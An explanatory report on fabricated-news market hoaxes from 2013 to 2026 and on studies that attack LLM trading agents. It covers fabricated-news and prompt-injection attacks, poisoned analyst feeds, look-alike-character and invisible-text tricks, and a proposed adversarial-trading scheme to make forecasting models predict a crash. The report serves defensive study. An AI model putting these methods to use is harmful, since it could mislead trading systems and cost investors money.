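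Stop-loss orders may have added to the selling. These are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level, and they don't require software that reads the news. Whoever sold first, automated orders of some kind must have made up much of the selling that followed. Shortly before the hoax, Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had said that high-frequency traders accounted for 56 percent of the US stock market. According to Infowarrior's *Twitter Hacking*, a mailing list's copy of a news report, he added that regulators "know little" about how those traders' algorithms behave.

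The media researchers Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford studied the 2013 hoax and found many analysts who thought high-frequency traders were involved. But nobody knows for sure what caused the fall, according to *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015), an article on their research. Firms keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders can't check. Regulators published a study of the 2010 flash crash that traced much of the selling to one firm's algorithm, but there is no comparable study of the hoax, so the order of events has to be inferred.

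### Did bots help?

Cascio correctly forecast the planted story and the fall in prices, but it is less clear that the bots he forecast were involved. Gambini writes that users reposted the false report 4,000 times in less than five minutes. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), which models how opinions spread among traders, gives about the same number in less than one minute. That is at least 13 reposts a second on the first account and 67 on the second. AP had millions of followers, so people could have produced either rate without bots.

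Bots can make a false report look more widely believed than it is. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes bots that reposted false accusations after the Boston Marathon bombing, which happened eight days before the AP hoax. It also warns that automatic trading systems can't check facts. A program that treats popularity as a sign of importance would be especially easy to mislead this way.

The best-known example is Cynk Technology, an obscure company whose shares rose from less than 10 cents to more than $20 within weeks in 2014. Its market value passed $6 billion, according to *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015). *The Rise of Social Bots* attributes the rise to an orchestrated online discussion that led trading algorithms to trade heavily in the shares. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018) give the same account in *Cashtag piggybacking*, a study of bots in posts about shares.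 Both papers treat it as a short anecdote, and Cresci and colleagues wrongly attribute the hacked account in the 2013 hoax to a US press officer.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of research, includes the argument that bots promoting shares are probably meant to fool algorithms, because they are so crude that few human investors would trust them. That is reasonable evidence of what the bots' owners intended, but it doesn't show that the bots fooled any algorithm. If the usual account of Cynk is right, that case is more like the SHERPA scenario, in which an attacker promotes misleading messages over a long period, than the AP hoax is. However, the false discussion of Cynk drove the price up, and it affected one tiny company.

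### The Pentagon photograph of 2023

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph supposedly showing smoke beside the Pentagon preceded a much smaller market fall. AI had probably generated the picture, but nobody has established who made it. It first appeared on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). A Twitter account with a verification badge that presented itself as a news organisation posted it at about 8:42 a.m., according to Saliba's *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (2023).

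The stock market opened at 9:30, but prices did not react until after 10. By then the Russian state broadcaster RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a fake Bloomberg News account had spread the claim to much larger audiences. NBC Palm Springs (2023) reported that the Dow fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had recovered by 10:13. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent.

In 2013, the Twitter badge on AP's account confirmed that the account belonged to AP, which is partly why so many people believed the hoax. By 2023 anyone could buy a badge for a monthly fee, so the one on the false Bloomberg account was poor evidence of who ran it.

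The market had recovered before the official correction came. The fire department of Arlington County, where the Pentagon is, denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact. Traders had evidently either learned some other way that there was no explosion, perhaps from journalists or people near the building, or never taken the picture very seriously.

The photograph may have had little to do with the fall. Shares often move by 0.3 percent in a few minutes, and investors were already nervous because the US government was close to defaulting on its debt. Snopes says only that the photograph "may have" caused the fall. The timing makes a link likely, but the evidence is much weaker than for the 2013 fall, which began within seconds of the post.

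### The tariff headline of 2025

US shares were falling on the morning of 7 April 2025 because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, gave an interview, and someone misinterpreted one of his comments to mean that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found appeared about two hours after the interview, on an account with about 800 followers.

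Dozens of accounts with blue badges reshared the claim. Traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange by about 10:12, according to Michigan Public (2025). About a minute later the claim appeared on "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. In *When a Fake Headline Shakes the Market*, the monitoring firm PeakMetrics found that the television channel CNBC was showing the headline by 10:15 and that Reuters sent an alert citing CNBC at 10:19. At 10:39 a White House account called the headline "fake news".

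The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 and lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. It closed 0.2 percent down. The rise started about five minutes before the Walter Bloomberg post, which Fortune (2025) treats as the beginning of the episode, and ended before the Reuters alert. Either much smaller accounts started the rise, or shares were already recovering for another reason and the headline then pushed them higher.

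Estimates of the rise differ because they start from different points. Fortune gives more than 7 percent, and Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8 percent swing in about 30 minutes. The index rose from 4.7 percent below the previous close at its low that morning to 3.4 percent above it at its peak, a climb of 8.5 percent (1.034 ÷ 0.953), but some of that climb came before the headline. The Journal's figure of nearly 6 percent is the best estimate of the report's own effect because it starts from the level just before the headline appeared on CNBC and Reuters.

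The move was about 18 times as large as the 2013 one in dollars, but only about six times as large in percentage terms, because the companies in the index were worth roughly three times as much by 2025.

The corrections were less orderly than they appear from the White House's post. CNBC's reporters had repeatedly said on air that the White House had not confirmed the news, and the channel corrected its headline within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact. Reuters withdrew its story. Prices had started to fall well before 10:39, so many traders didn't wait for the official denial.

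A simple check for a second source would not have caught the false claim, because the outlets were repeating one another. Walter Bloomberg credited Reuters, CNBC repeated Walter Bloomberg's post, and Reuters cited CNBC. By 10:19 a person or a program would have found three apparent sources, all based on one misunderstanding. PeakMetrics counted about 5,100 posts on X between 10:15 and 10:39 that mentioned a tariff pause, but the count doesn't show how many came from bots.

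### The tanker post of 2026

The closest case in 2026 came on 10 March, during the war with Iran, when US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's account on X posted that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Much of the world's oil passes through the strait, and traders had spent days preparing for a long closure. The post suggested that supplies would soon recover. US crude fell by as much as 19 percent, and one fund that tracks oil futures lost $84 million in market value in ten minutes, according to Fortune (2026).

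No escort had taken place. *White House denies US military escorted tanker in Hormuz after deleted post* (Al Jazeera) reports that the post went up at about 1:02 p.m. and was deleted within half an hour. The White House then denied the claim. The Energy Department told the news agency AFP that its staff had captioned a video incorrectly, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Wright took responsibility two days later.

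The 19 percent overstates the post's effect because oil was already falling. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) says that oil "extended declines" after the post, but working out how much of the fall came earlier would require the price at 1:01 p.m. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) put the price at about $81 a barrel at 1:40 p.m., 14 percent below Monday's settlement price, which implies a settlement price of about $94. If Fortune used the same baseline, oil had fallen to about $76 before partly recovering.

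This was the hardest of the four reports to doubt, because it came from the energy secretary's real account. Bloomberg was among the news organisations that first reported the escort as fact, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*. Any trading program that checked the claim's source would have found a real government account.

### Why none of these cases was data poisoning

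| | April 2013 | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Hackers using AP's Twitter account | Unknown maker of a fake photograph | Misread remark, first found on a small X account | Wrong caption on the energy secretary's X account |
| **Role of bots** | Possible, but unproven | Unproven; large accounts spread it | Unproven; badge-holding accounts and news media spread it | None reported |
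| **Size** | S&P 500 down about 0.9% | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | S&P 500 up nearly 6%, then back down | US crude down as much as 19%, partly before the post |
| **Duration** | About 5 minutes for the S&P 500, 10 for the Dow | About 7 minutes | About 33 minutes | Partial recovery within 40 minutes |
| **Who corrected it** | AP and the White House | Arlington County's fire department | CNBC, the White House and Reuters | The White House, after the post's deletion |

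In all four cases, false information reached traders and their programs on the day of the incident. The 2013 and 2023 reports were fabricated, while those of 2025 and 2026 began as human mistakes. None of the cases required tampering with a trading model's training data, and many of the programs may not have learned from data at all. A stop-loss order, for example, is a fixed instruction, and a keyword search can use a list that a programmer typed in.

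Clean training data would not have helped in 2013, because even a sound sentiment classifier would have scored the false report as terrible news. A poisoned classifier would make a different kind of error, such as scoring an ordinary company announcement as a disaster. People who read the announcement would not understand why the price was falling.

If developers later trained a model on news and prices from 2013, the data would include the false report, the fall and the quick recovery. A model that learned from this data to expect a rebound after a hoax would have learned something true about the market. The report would count as data poisoning only if someone had planted it to corrupt what models learned, and nothing suggests that the hackers intended that.

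## How do AI trading agents respond to fabricated news?

In tests on past market data, AI trading agents often changed a decision after reading one fabricated news item. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) changed 62 percent of a simple agent's decisions this way, using only text that anyone could have posted online. But many of the changed decisions were purchases, and in the main test the agent did not own the stocks it was deciding about. The result shows that such agents are easy to mislead, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would join a panic.

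### From prices and news to an order

On each trading day, Wang and Saxena's agent receives two kinds of input. The market snapshot m contains recent prices, trading volume and technical indicators, such as averages of past prices that show a trend. The text x contains news, social media posts and other commentary. The agent π turns them into an order:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

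The action is buy, sell or hold. The take-profit price, the counterpart of a stop-loss, is the price at which the position closes automatically to secure a gain.

The agent is about 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It has instructions to follow the trend and hold only one position at a time. The model receives the prices and the news together as text, and nothing checks whether a news item is true before it affects the order.

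Agents like this can now trade with real money. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com introduced their own services. By September, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 such accounts, according to Wang and Saxena's earlier survey of trading agents, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). That number doesn't show how many of the agents trade on news or how much money they control.

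### Fabricated news and planted instructions

The attacker in the October study can only post text where the agent's news feed will collect it, such as on a social network or an investor forum. They don't know which model the agent uses and can't take over a news agency's account the way the hackers did in 2013.

Wang and Saxena first recorded what the agent would do with ordinary news about each of 15 US stocks, then added a fabricated item and ran it again. Their experiments covered about 10,000 decisions in total. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. To check for random variation, they also repeated the ordinary case 150 times, and the decision never changed.

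For comparison, they tried prompt injection, in which the added text contains instructions meant to override the agent's own.

| Added text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| An invented event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| One claim that seems to come from several sources | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claims about the market's mood | 51% |
| **All fabricated information** | **62%** |
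| **Prompt injection** | **14%** |

Prompt injection, the better-known threat to language models, worked poorly here because the planted instructions conflicted with the agent's task. Acting on news is part of that task, so fabricated news creates no such conflict. A model that scores well on prompt injection tests may therefore still be unsafe as a trader.

The comparison slightly understates how well prompt injection works, because a quarter of those attacks tried to misuse the agent's tools and this agent had none. Excluding those attacks raises prompt injection's success rate to 16 percent, so fabricated information succeeded 3.8 times as often, not 4.5. The two groups overlap a little too, because the texts with one-sided evidence also instructed the agent to rely on that evidence alone. Neither problem comes close to explaining the whole gap.

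Two of the invented events changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Repetitions on the same stock are not independent, so it is safer to count this as 15 successes out of 15. A true success rate of 82 percent would produce that result about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate could be somewhat below 100 percent.

### How much does the source matter?

The agent responded strongly to surface signs of credibility. In one test, a fabricated claim changed the agent's decision in every run. When Wang and Saxena removed the features that made it look like a news report, such as its attribution to a source, the same claim never changed the decision. Wording that presented a claim as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60 to 80 percent. The fall from 100 percent to zero comes from only one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording.

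A filter can't rely on these signs to catch fabrications, because genuine breaking news has them too. A filter that judges only the text and blocks 90 percent of false reports will also block about 90 percent of true reports with the same features. It needs other information, such as the item's provenance or a report from an independent source. In their September survey of 15 published trading-agent designs, Wang and Saxena found none that described checking both provenance and independent reports.

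In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested a system related to trading agents, in which language models search 17.4 million news articles and estimate the probability of an event, such as a company's insolvency. One fabricated article moved 56 percent of the eligible forecasts across the 50 percent line. Five fabricated articles raised the estimated probability by about 0.21, whether Lu and Zhang labelled them as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

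The two results may be compatible. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name attached to an article, while Wang and Saxena removed the attribution from the claim itself. A model could ignore a change of publisher and still respond to a missing attribution. The tasks also differ, since a small change in a probability need not change a trade.

Lu and Zhang's figures also include a good deal of noise. Rerunning the same forecasts moved 12 percent of them across the threshold. Adding five articles written to favour neither answer moved 30 percent upwards across it, compared with 74 percent for five fabricated articles. More than a third of the apparent effect therefore came from adding relevant articles of any kind.

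### Do larger models resist better?

Wang and Saxena ran five of their strongest attacks against two more capable OpenAI models, using five stocks.

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague claims about the market's mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| One claim, apparently from several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
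| **Average** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

(The average counts the first row twice, because two of the five attacks used invented events.)

Invented indicators never misled GPT-4o, probably because it could compare them with the real ones in its market data. It had nothing to compare invented events with. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better on invented events but worse on indicators. Invented events never changed GPT-5's decision on the two stocks where it had planned to do nothing, but they changed it in 33 to 100 percent of attempts on the other three. The table covers only 25 combinations of stock and attack, so it is better evidence that GPT-5 can be misled than that it is no safer than GPT-4o.

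In these tests and the main one, the fabricated item came at the end of the feed under a label that marked it as adversarial. For 12 attacks that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini, Wang and Saxena also placed the item at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline, which is closer to what a real agent would receive.

| Model | Success with the label | Success as an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
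| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the fabricated news item when it was labelled, but not when the label was removed. The item's position also changed, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, a cautious buyer who relied on the labelled test would have chosen this model for an immunity it did not show in the unlabelled one.

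Wang and Saxena did not test the strongest models of late 2026. They argue that retail agents will use small, fast models because larger ones cost more and news loses its value within minutes. The cost argument is reasonable, but the speed argument fits their own agent poorly, since it works from daily prices and could take another minute to reach a decision.

### Does a team of agents help?

Many trading systems divide the work among several AI agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks. They used one attack of each kind and the same final trader as before.

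| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

In the 9 percent arrangement, the aggregator combined the analysts' reports into a cautious summary, and the trader usually didn't act on it. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, so the agents hadn't filtered it out. Debate helped little because the analysts repeated the story to one another, and the trader then received what looked like agreement. All three analysts had the same news feed, so their agreement added no evidence.

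These rates use the single agent's original decisions as the baseline for both teams. When the baseline is each team's own decisions without the attack, the rates are 10 percent for the aggregator team and 84 percent for the debating team.

A team that ignored all dramatic news would also score well on this test. The ordinary feeds led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks, so the experiment can't show whether the aggregator team would act on a true report of a similar event. An investor would need to know this before paying for the extra agents.

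Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found that no arrangement was safe in general. They replaced 10 percent of the articles given to one analyst with fabricated ones. They call this data poisoning, although they did not alter the model's training data. The tests covered Bitcoin and four large US stocks over the first three months of 2026. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the final decision to the one the attacker wanted on a day when the system would otherwise have decided differently, which is a stricter standard than counting any change.

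| How three analysts' reports become a decision | GPT-4.1, towards selling | GPT-4.1, towards buying | Qwen3, towards selling | Qwen3, towards buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others', then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent decides from all three | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

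Majority voting with GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect against false bad news but the worst choice against false good news. One misled analyst out of three can't win a vote alone, but on 44.6 percent of the days in the buying test, at least one of the other two already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote completed a majority. Voting protects a system only when the honest analysts agree with one another, and they are least likely to agree when the market is hard to interpret.

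The last column is less reliable than the others because Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 decisions for the attacker to change.

In a fuller system with separate researchers, a trader and a risk manager, fabricated articles moved 22 percent of decisions to selling and 19 percent to buying. Raising the fabricated share of articles from 10 to 80 percent increased the share of decisions moved to buying only to 31 percent. Other information, such as prices and social media, evidently limited the effect of the fabricated news.

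### Other defences

One of three defences Lu and Zhang tested for their forecasting systems was to accept only articles from well-known publishers. This reduced the effect of fabricated articles from obscure websites to the level of random noise, but it gave no protection when the articles carried a well-known publisher's name. For the defence to work, the system would have to verify the publisher's name, for example through a signed feed.

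The second defence made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This worked almost completely against one fabricated article. With five, 52 percent of forecasts still crossed the line, because the fabricated articles could make up most of the evidence. The third defence removed text that a language model can predict unusually well, as is often the case with machine-written text. It caught every fabricated article in its original form, but after a small change in how the articles were generated, 67 percent of forecasts crossed the line.

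A forecaster that kept only the 5 most relevant articles was more accurate on ordinary news than a version that kept 10, but it was easier to mislead. Fabricated articles written to fit a question tend to look highly relevant, so the stricter selection kept most of them and dropped genuine ones. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of the 10.

Comparing news with price history may also help. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small, misleading changes to real news and gave the results to an agent trading Bitcoin. They also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. An attacker who can only post news could not do this. Over 60 trading days, the agent changed 16 decisions (26.67 percent), compared with 11 (18.33 percent) when it also received a summary of recent price movements and similar past periods. Chance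 could easily explain a difference of five decisions.

### Would the agents sell in a panic?

A panic happens when many owners sell at once, which Wang and Saxena's main test doesn't measure directly. In 990 further runs based on particular kinds of event, fake good news changed more decisions than fake bad news in every matched pair. Fake reports of good earnings changed 71 percent of decisions, compared with 22 percent for fake reports of bad earnings. A rumour of a friendly takeover changed 78 percent, compared with 40 percent for a rumour that the authorities would block one.

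The agent owned none of the shares, so good news gave it a reason to buy, while bad news often supported a plan to do nothing. In those cases, the attack would count as a failure even if the agent had fully accepted the false report, so the result doesn't mean that the agent was more sceptical of bad news.

In 474 of 543 successful attacks, the agent made the trade that the false news implied. In another 60, bad news made it cancel a planned purchase. Cancelled purchases can also deepen a crash, as traders' withdrawn offers did in 2013.

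When Wang and Saxena gave the agent shares to begin with, the success rate fell to zero on all five stocks tested. The agent was already about to sell, whether the position was making or losing money, so bad news could only lead it to do what it had planned. We therefore can't infer from this result how an owner with no plan to sell would react.

Wang and Saxena's September experiment is better evidence on that question. They gave shares to agents based on three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold all their shares after one fabricated headline, and did the same after a fake press release from 2000 that had briefly cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the experiment shows that a false report can make an AI agent sell shares it owns.

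In the October study, a false report about one company changed decisions about another only 7 percent of the time, mostly between technology companies with related businesses. To cause selling across the market, an attacker would need a false report about something that affects most companies. The closest category in the experiment was invented economic data, which changed 49 percent of decisions.

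The attack's average success rate was 70 percent when the agent was in aggressive mode and 28 percent when it was in conservative mode. Conservative mode cut the rate to zero on the three stocks where the agent had planned to do nothing, but the rate stayed at 70 percent on the two where it had planned to buy. An owner who chooses conservative mode for financial reasons may therefore also get some protection against fabricated news.

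The most important missing test is of how agents respond to a correction. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed, and the fabricated item still succeeded every time on three stocks. But the extra headlines were general market news, and none denied the false claim. In the White House hoax of 2013, denials arrived within minutes. These experiments don't show whether an agent would wait for a denial, reverse its trade after one, or continue to act on the first report.

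### How much money did misled systems lose?

Before trading agents became common, researchers had shown that altered text could mislead stock prediction models. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested three models on tweets and prices for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attack added a retweet with one word replaced by a similar one. Depending on the model and method, this reversed 12 to 20 percent of correct predictions, compared with 5 to 12 percent for random changes. In a two-year simulation starting with $10,000, the attack caused an extra loss of $3,200.

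The altered retweets were adversarial examples. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, said in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that a manipulator would not need access to an investor's model. But the experiment used the models' internal calculations to choose the words, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work without that access. The models were academic, and investors probably didn't use them directly.

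*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested a more complete system, in which one model forecast prices and a language model matched headlines to companies and scored them as good or bad news. Without an attack, the system earned 19.2 percent over 14 months of simulated trading in ten large US stocks.

The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. One attack used look-alike characters in the company's name to prevent the system from matching the headline to the stock. Another used text invisible to human readers to change the score. Both require more access than the ability to post, such as the access of a dishonest editor or someone who can tamper with the news feed.

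The worst attack cut the return by 17.7 percentage points, almost wiping out the profit. On average, the two versions lowered the return by 3.7 and 3.2 points, and some attacks raised it, by as much as 4.6 points. The worst and best results for the look-alike characters came from consecutive days, 28 and 29 February 2024, in the first month of the simulation. An early change to one trade affects the money available for all later ones, so luck probably explains much of the difference. The 17.7-point drop shows how much damage an attack on one day can do, but it overstates what an attacker could expect on average.

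The effect of look-alike characters depended heavily on the model. They changed the return by an average of 4.5 points in either direction with FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, 2.0 points with GPT-5, and only 0.5 points with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a program that replaced the look-alike characters they had used with ordinary ones. It stopped that attack every time, but other substitutions could still get through. The program would not work against fabricated news, which is written in ordinary characters.

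Researchers asked 27 finance professionals how realistic it was that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. Fifteen said it was somewhat realistic, and nine said it was very realistic. Nineteen said that using AI for news-based trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also found that fabricated news reduced returns. In a simulated month, an agent that could choose its own tools and steps earned 7.81 percent without the extra news feed, 11.59 percent with real news and 5.26 percent with fabricated news. Its largest fall from a peak hardly changed, from 4.67 to 4.92 percent, so the false news mostly reduced its profits and did not cause a collapse.

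A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83 percent with fabricated news. Yan and colleagues conclude that its design partly protected it. That may be right, but the comparison includes no run of this agent with real news, and in their other experiments it earned less than 1 percent without interference. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much the fixed steps protected it.

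How often an attack changes a trading agent's decisions is generally a poor guide to how much money the agent loses. In Liu and colleagues' Bitcoin test, the most successful attack lowered the return only from 23.50 to 22.27 percent, and three less successful ones raised it. Na and colleagues calculated the effect of changing one day's decision in a $100,000 portfolio. Fabricated articles produced an average gain of $4 per attempt, and the typical successful attack didn't change the portfolio's value, often because the new decision was to sell something the system didn't own. Repeated attacks did more harm, with daily false good news reducing the majority-vote system's lead over a buy-and-hold strategy from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

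Wang and Saxena found that one false report made little difference to an account's value after two months. A continuing campaign of bad news cost an account that started with $10,000 an average of $309, while a campaign of good news earned $1,309 because the market was rising. But each false report in the good-news campaign led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock, or 80 percent of the $20,000 it could spend, including borrowed money.

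## Could misled trading models crash a whole market?

Misled trading models could probably deepen a fall in share prices, but nobody has shown that an attacker could use them to crash a whole market. Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that an attacker could, in *The Black Tuesday Attack*. They did not run an attack or test a model, but they argue that earlier research has already shown that most parts of such an attack work.

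The attacker buys and sells real shares, without spreading false news, until the resulting prices form an adversarial example. The price changes look ordinary to a person but lead forecasting models to predict a crash.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Many investment firms act on the predictions of forecasting models, and they train these models on much the same public data, such as past prices, trading volumes and economic statistics.
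2. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. An attacker who finds prices that mislead a home-made model can therefore mislead the firms' models without ever seeing them.
3. Small changes in the prices of a few companies' shares are enough to cause the mistake, and the attacker can produce those changes by trading.
4. When enough models predict a crash, their owners sell, or the models sell by themselves. Prices fall, the prediction comes true and more owners sell.

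To explain why a few companies might be enough, Hofweber and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put coloured spots on a pair of glasses, and a face recognition model then identified the man wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich. The researchers controlled only the glasses, much as an attacker in the market would control only shares that are cheap to move, mostly those of smaller companies.

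Hofweber and colleagues think "there is a good chance that" the attack "might work", but they can't say how good, and they don't claim that it would be reliable. They argue that a failed attempt would look like ordinary trading, so the attacker could try again.

### How similar are firms' models?

Firms keep their trading models secret, so Hofweber and colleagues can't compare them directly. They infer that the models are similar because anyone can obtain the same price history, and models that learn from it should find many of the same patterns.

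Firms' accounts to regulators give this premise mixed support. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) draws on conversations with market contacts about high-frequency trading firms and hedge funds that use systematic strategies. These firms mostly built their models in-house, and they had little reason to all use the same technique because none generally outperformed the others. When they used neural networks, it was mostly within rule-based systems that kept a person involved. Their trading strategies also combined price forecasts with risk limits and preferences about how long to hold a position.

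Even a model built in-house can learn from the same prices as everyone else's. The Bank warned that firms' trades could become more alike if many of them used the same few purchased or open-source models, relied on the same data sets or arrived at very similar designs.

Newer figures show that firms are giving AI more freedom, though not usually full control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits. Only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover financial services in general, so they don't show how many of these agents trade.

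### An experiment with altered prices

The best evidence that small price changes can mislead several trading models comes from *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The researchers trained three neural networks of different designs on minute-by-minute data for large US companies. Each network used 25 minutes of trading to predict whether a share's price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. On new data, the networks were right about two-thirds of the time.

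Nehemya and colleagues then altered the prices that the networks received. An attacker could do this by controlling a broker or intercepting its data feed, without moving the market. The attacker can't know future prices, so the researchers looked for one fixed set of small changes that would work on almost any 25-minute period.

If x is the true data, v is the set of changes and f is the model, the attack succeeds when

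f(x + v) = "rise"

The researchers calculated v from three days of trading in early January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks. The table gives their results for 15 companies in three price ranges.

| Average share price | Average change to the price | Inputs predicted to rise under attack | Predictions the attack changed | Predictions random noise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91% | 41% | 16% |
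| $545 | 15.2 cents | 90% | 40% | 16% |
| $141 | 3.6 cents | 94% | 44% | 18% |

The success rates of 90 percent or more can overstate the attack's effect, because they include inputs that the models would have predicted to rise anyway. Half of the test cases were real rises and half were real falls, so an unbiased model would predict a rise about half the time without any attack. The share of predicted falls that the attack turned into predicted rises is a better measure. If a model starts with 50 predicted falls in 100 cases and the attack turns 42 of them into predicted rises, that share is 84 percent. This is still a strong result for changes of less than 0.03 percent of the share price.

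The attack also carried over from one network to another. For IBM and Apple shares, changes calculated for one network made the other two predict a rise 93 to 95 percent of the time. However, all three networks learned from the same data and shared some of the code that prepared it. Nehemya and colleagues think the shared code probably explains the result. A crash would require the error to carry over between rival firms with different code, extra data and time horizons, and the experiment did not test this.

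It also did not test whether the attack could make models predict a fall. For simplicity, the researchers only pushed the networks towards predicting a rise. The attack was weakest in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the US market dropped sharply several times. The researchers suggest that changes calculated in a normal market worked less well in a falling one. Someone trying to start a panic would need to make models predict a fall in a calm market.

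Nehemya and colleagues found that retraining the models on altered examples made them harder to fool but less accurate. When altered examples made up 40 percent of the retraining data, the attack made the model predict a rise for about 70 percent of inputs, down from more than 90 percent. But accuracy on ordinary data fell from almost 70 percent to slightly below 60, and random guessing would score about 50. A trader could instead compare prices from several brokers to expose a falsified feed, but this costs money, and feeds can disagree for innocent reasons such as small time differences.

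### Could an attacker do this with real trades?

Comparing prices across brokers would not stop the attacker Hofweber and colleagues imagine, because that attacker's prices are real and every broker would report them. But controlling a market is much harder than controlling a data feed.

The initial cost need not be high. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at each cent above the current price of a $141 share. Buying 4,000 shares, for about $564,000, would raise the price by roughly four cents, about the average change in the experiment. A government could afford to do this for many companies. Keeping the price on the planned path for 25 minutes while everyone else is trading would be harder, since the price of a heavily traded share can move by four cents in seconds.

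*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether one trader could fool other firms' automated systems, and limited the size of the attacks to keep their cost down. Hofweber and colleagues cite this work when they say the required trades "should be doable". Nehemya and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the method is limited to shares with little trading because the list of waiting orders for a busier share can change completely before the attacker has finished.

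In Hofweber and colleagues' plan, the attacker avoids heavily traded shares, so the plan depends on small companies strongly affecting forecasts for the whole market. The Nasdaq index gives larger companies more weight, so a small company barely moves it directly. For the attack to work, a model would have to have learned that price changes in small companies predict changes in large ones. Hofweber and colleagues think this is possible, but they give no example of a model that has learned it.

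Other shares would also move during the attack and could spoil the pattern. The attacker could adjust the plan after each step, but Hofweber and colleagues know of no adequate study of this approach.

### When would a predicted crash cause itself?

A fall in prices feeds on itself when it causes more selling. Suppose that misled models sell enough to lower the market by s percent, and that every fall of 1 percent causes further sales that lower it by another g percent. The total fall is

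s + gs + g²s + … = s / (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If the first sales lower the market by 0.5 percent and g is 0.5, the total fall is 1 percent. If g is 0.9, the total is 5 percent. If g is 1 or more, the fall has no limit in this simple model, and only new buyers or a trading halt would end it.

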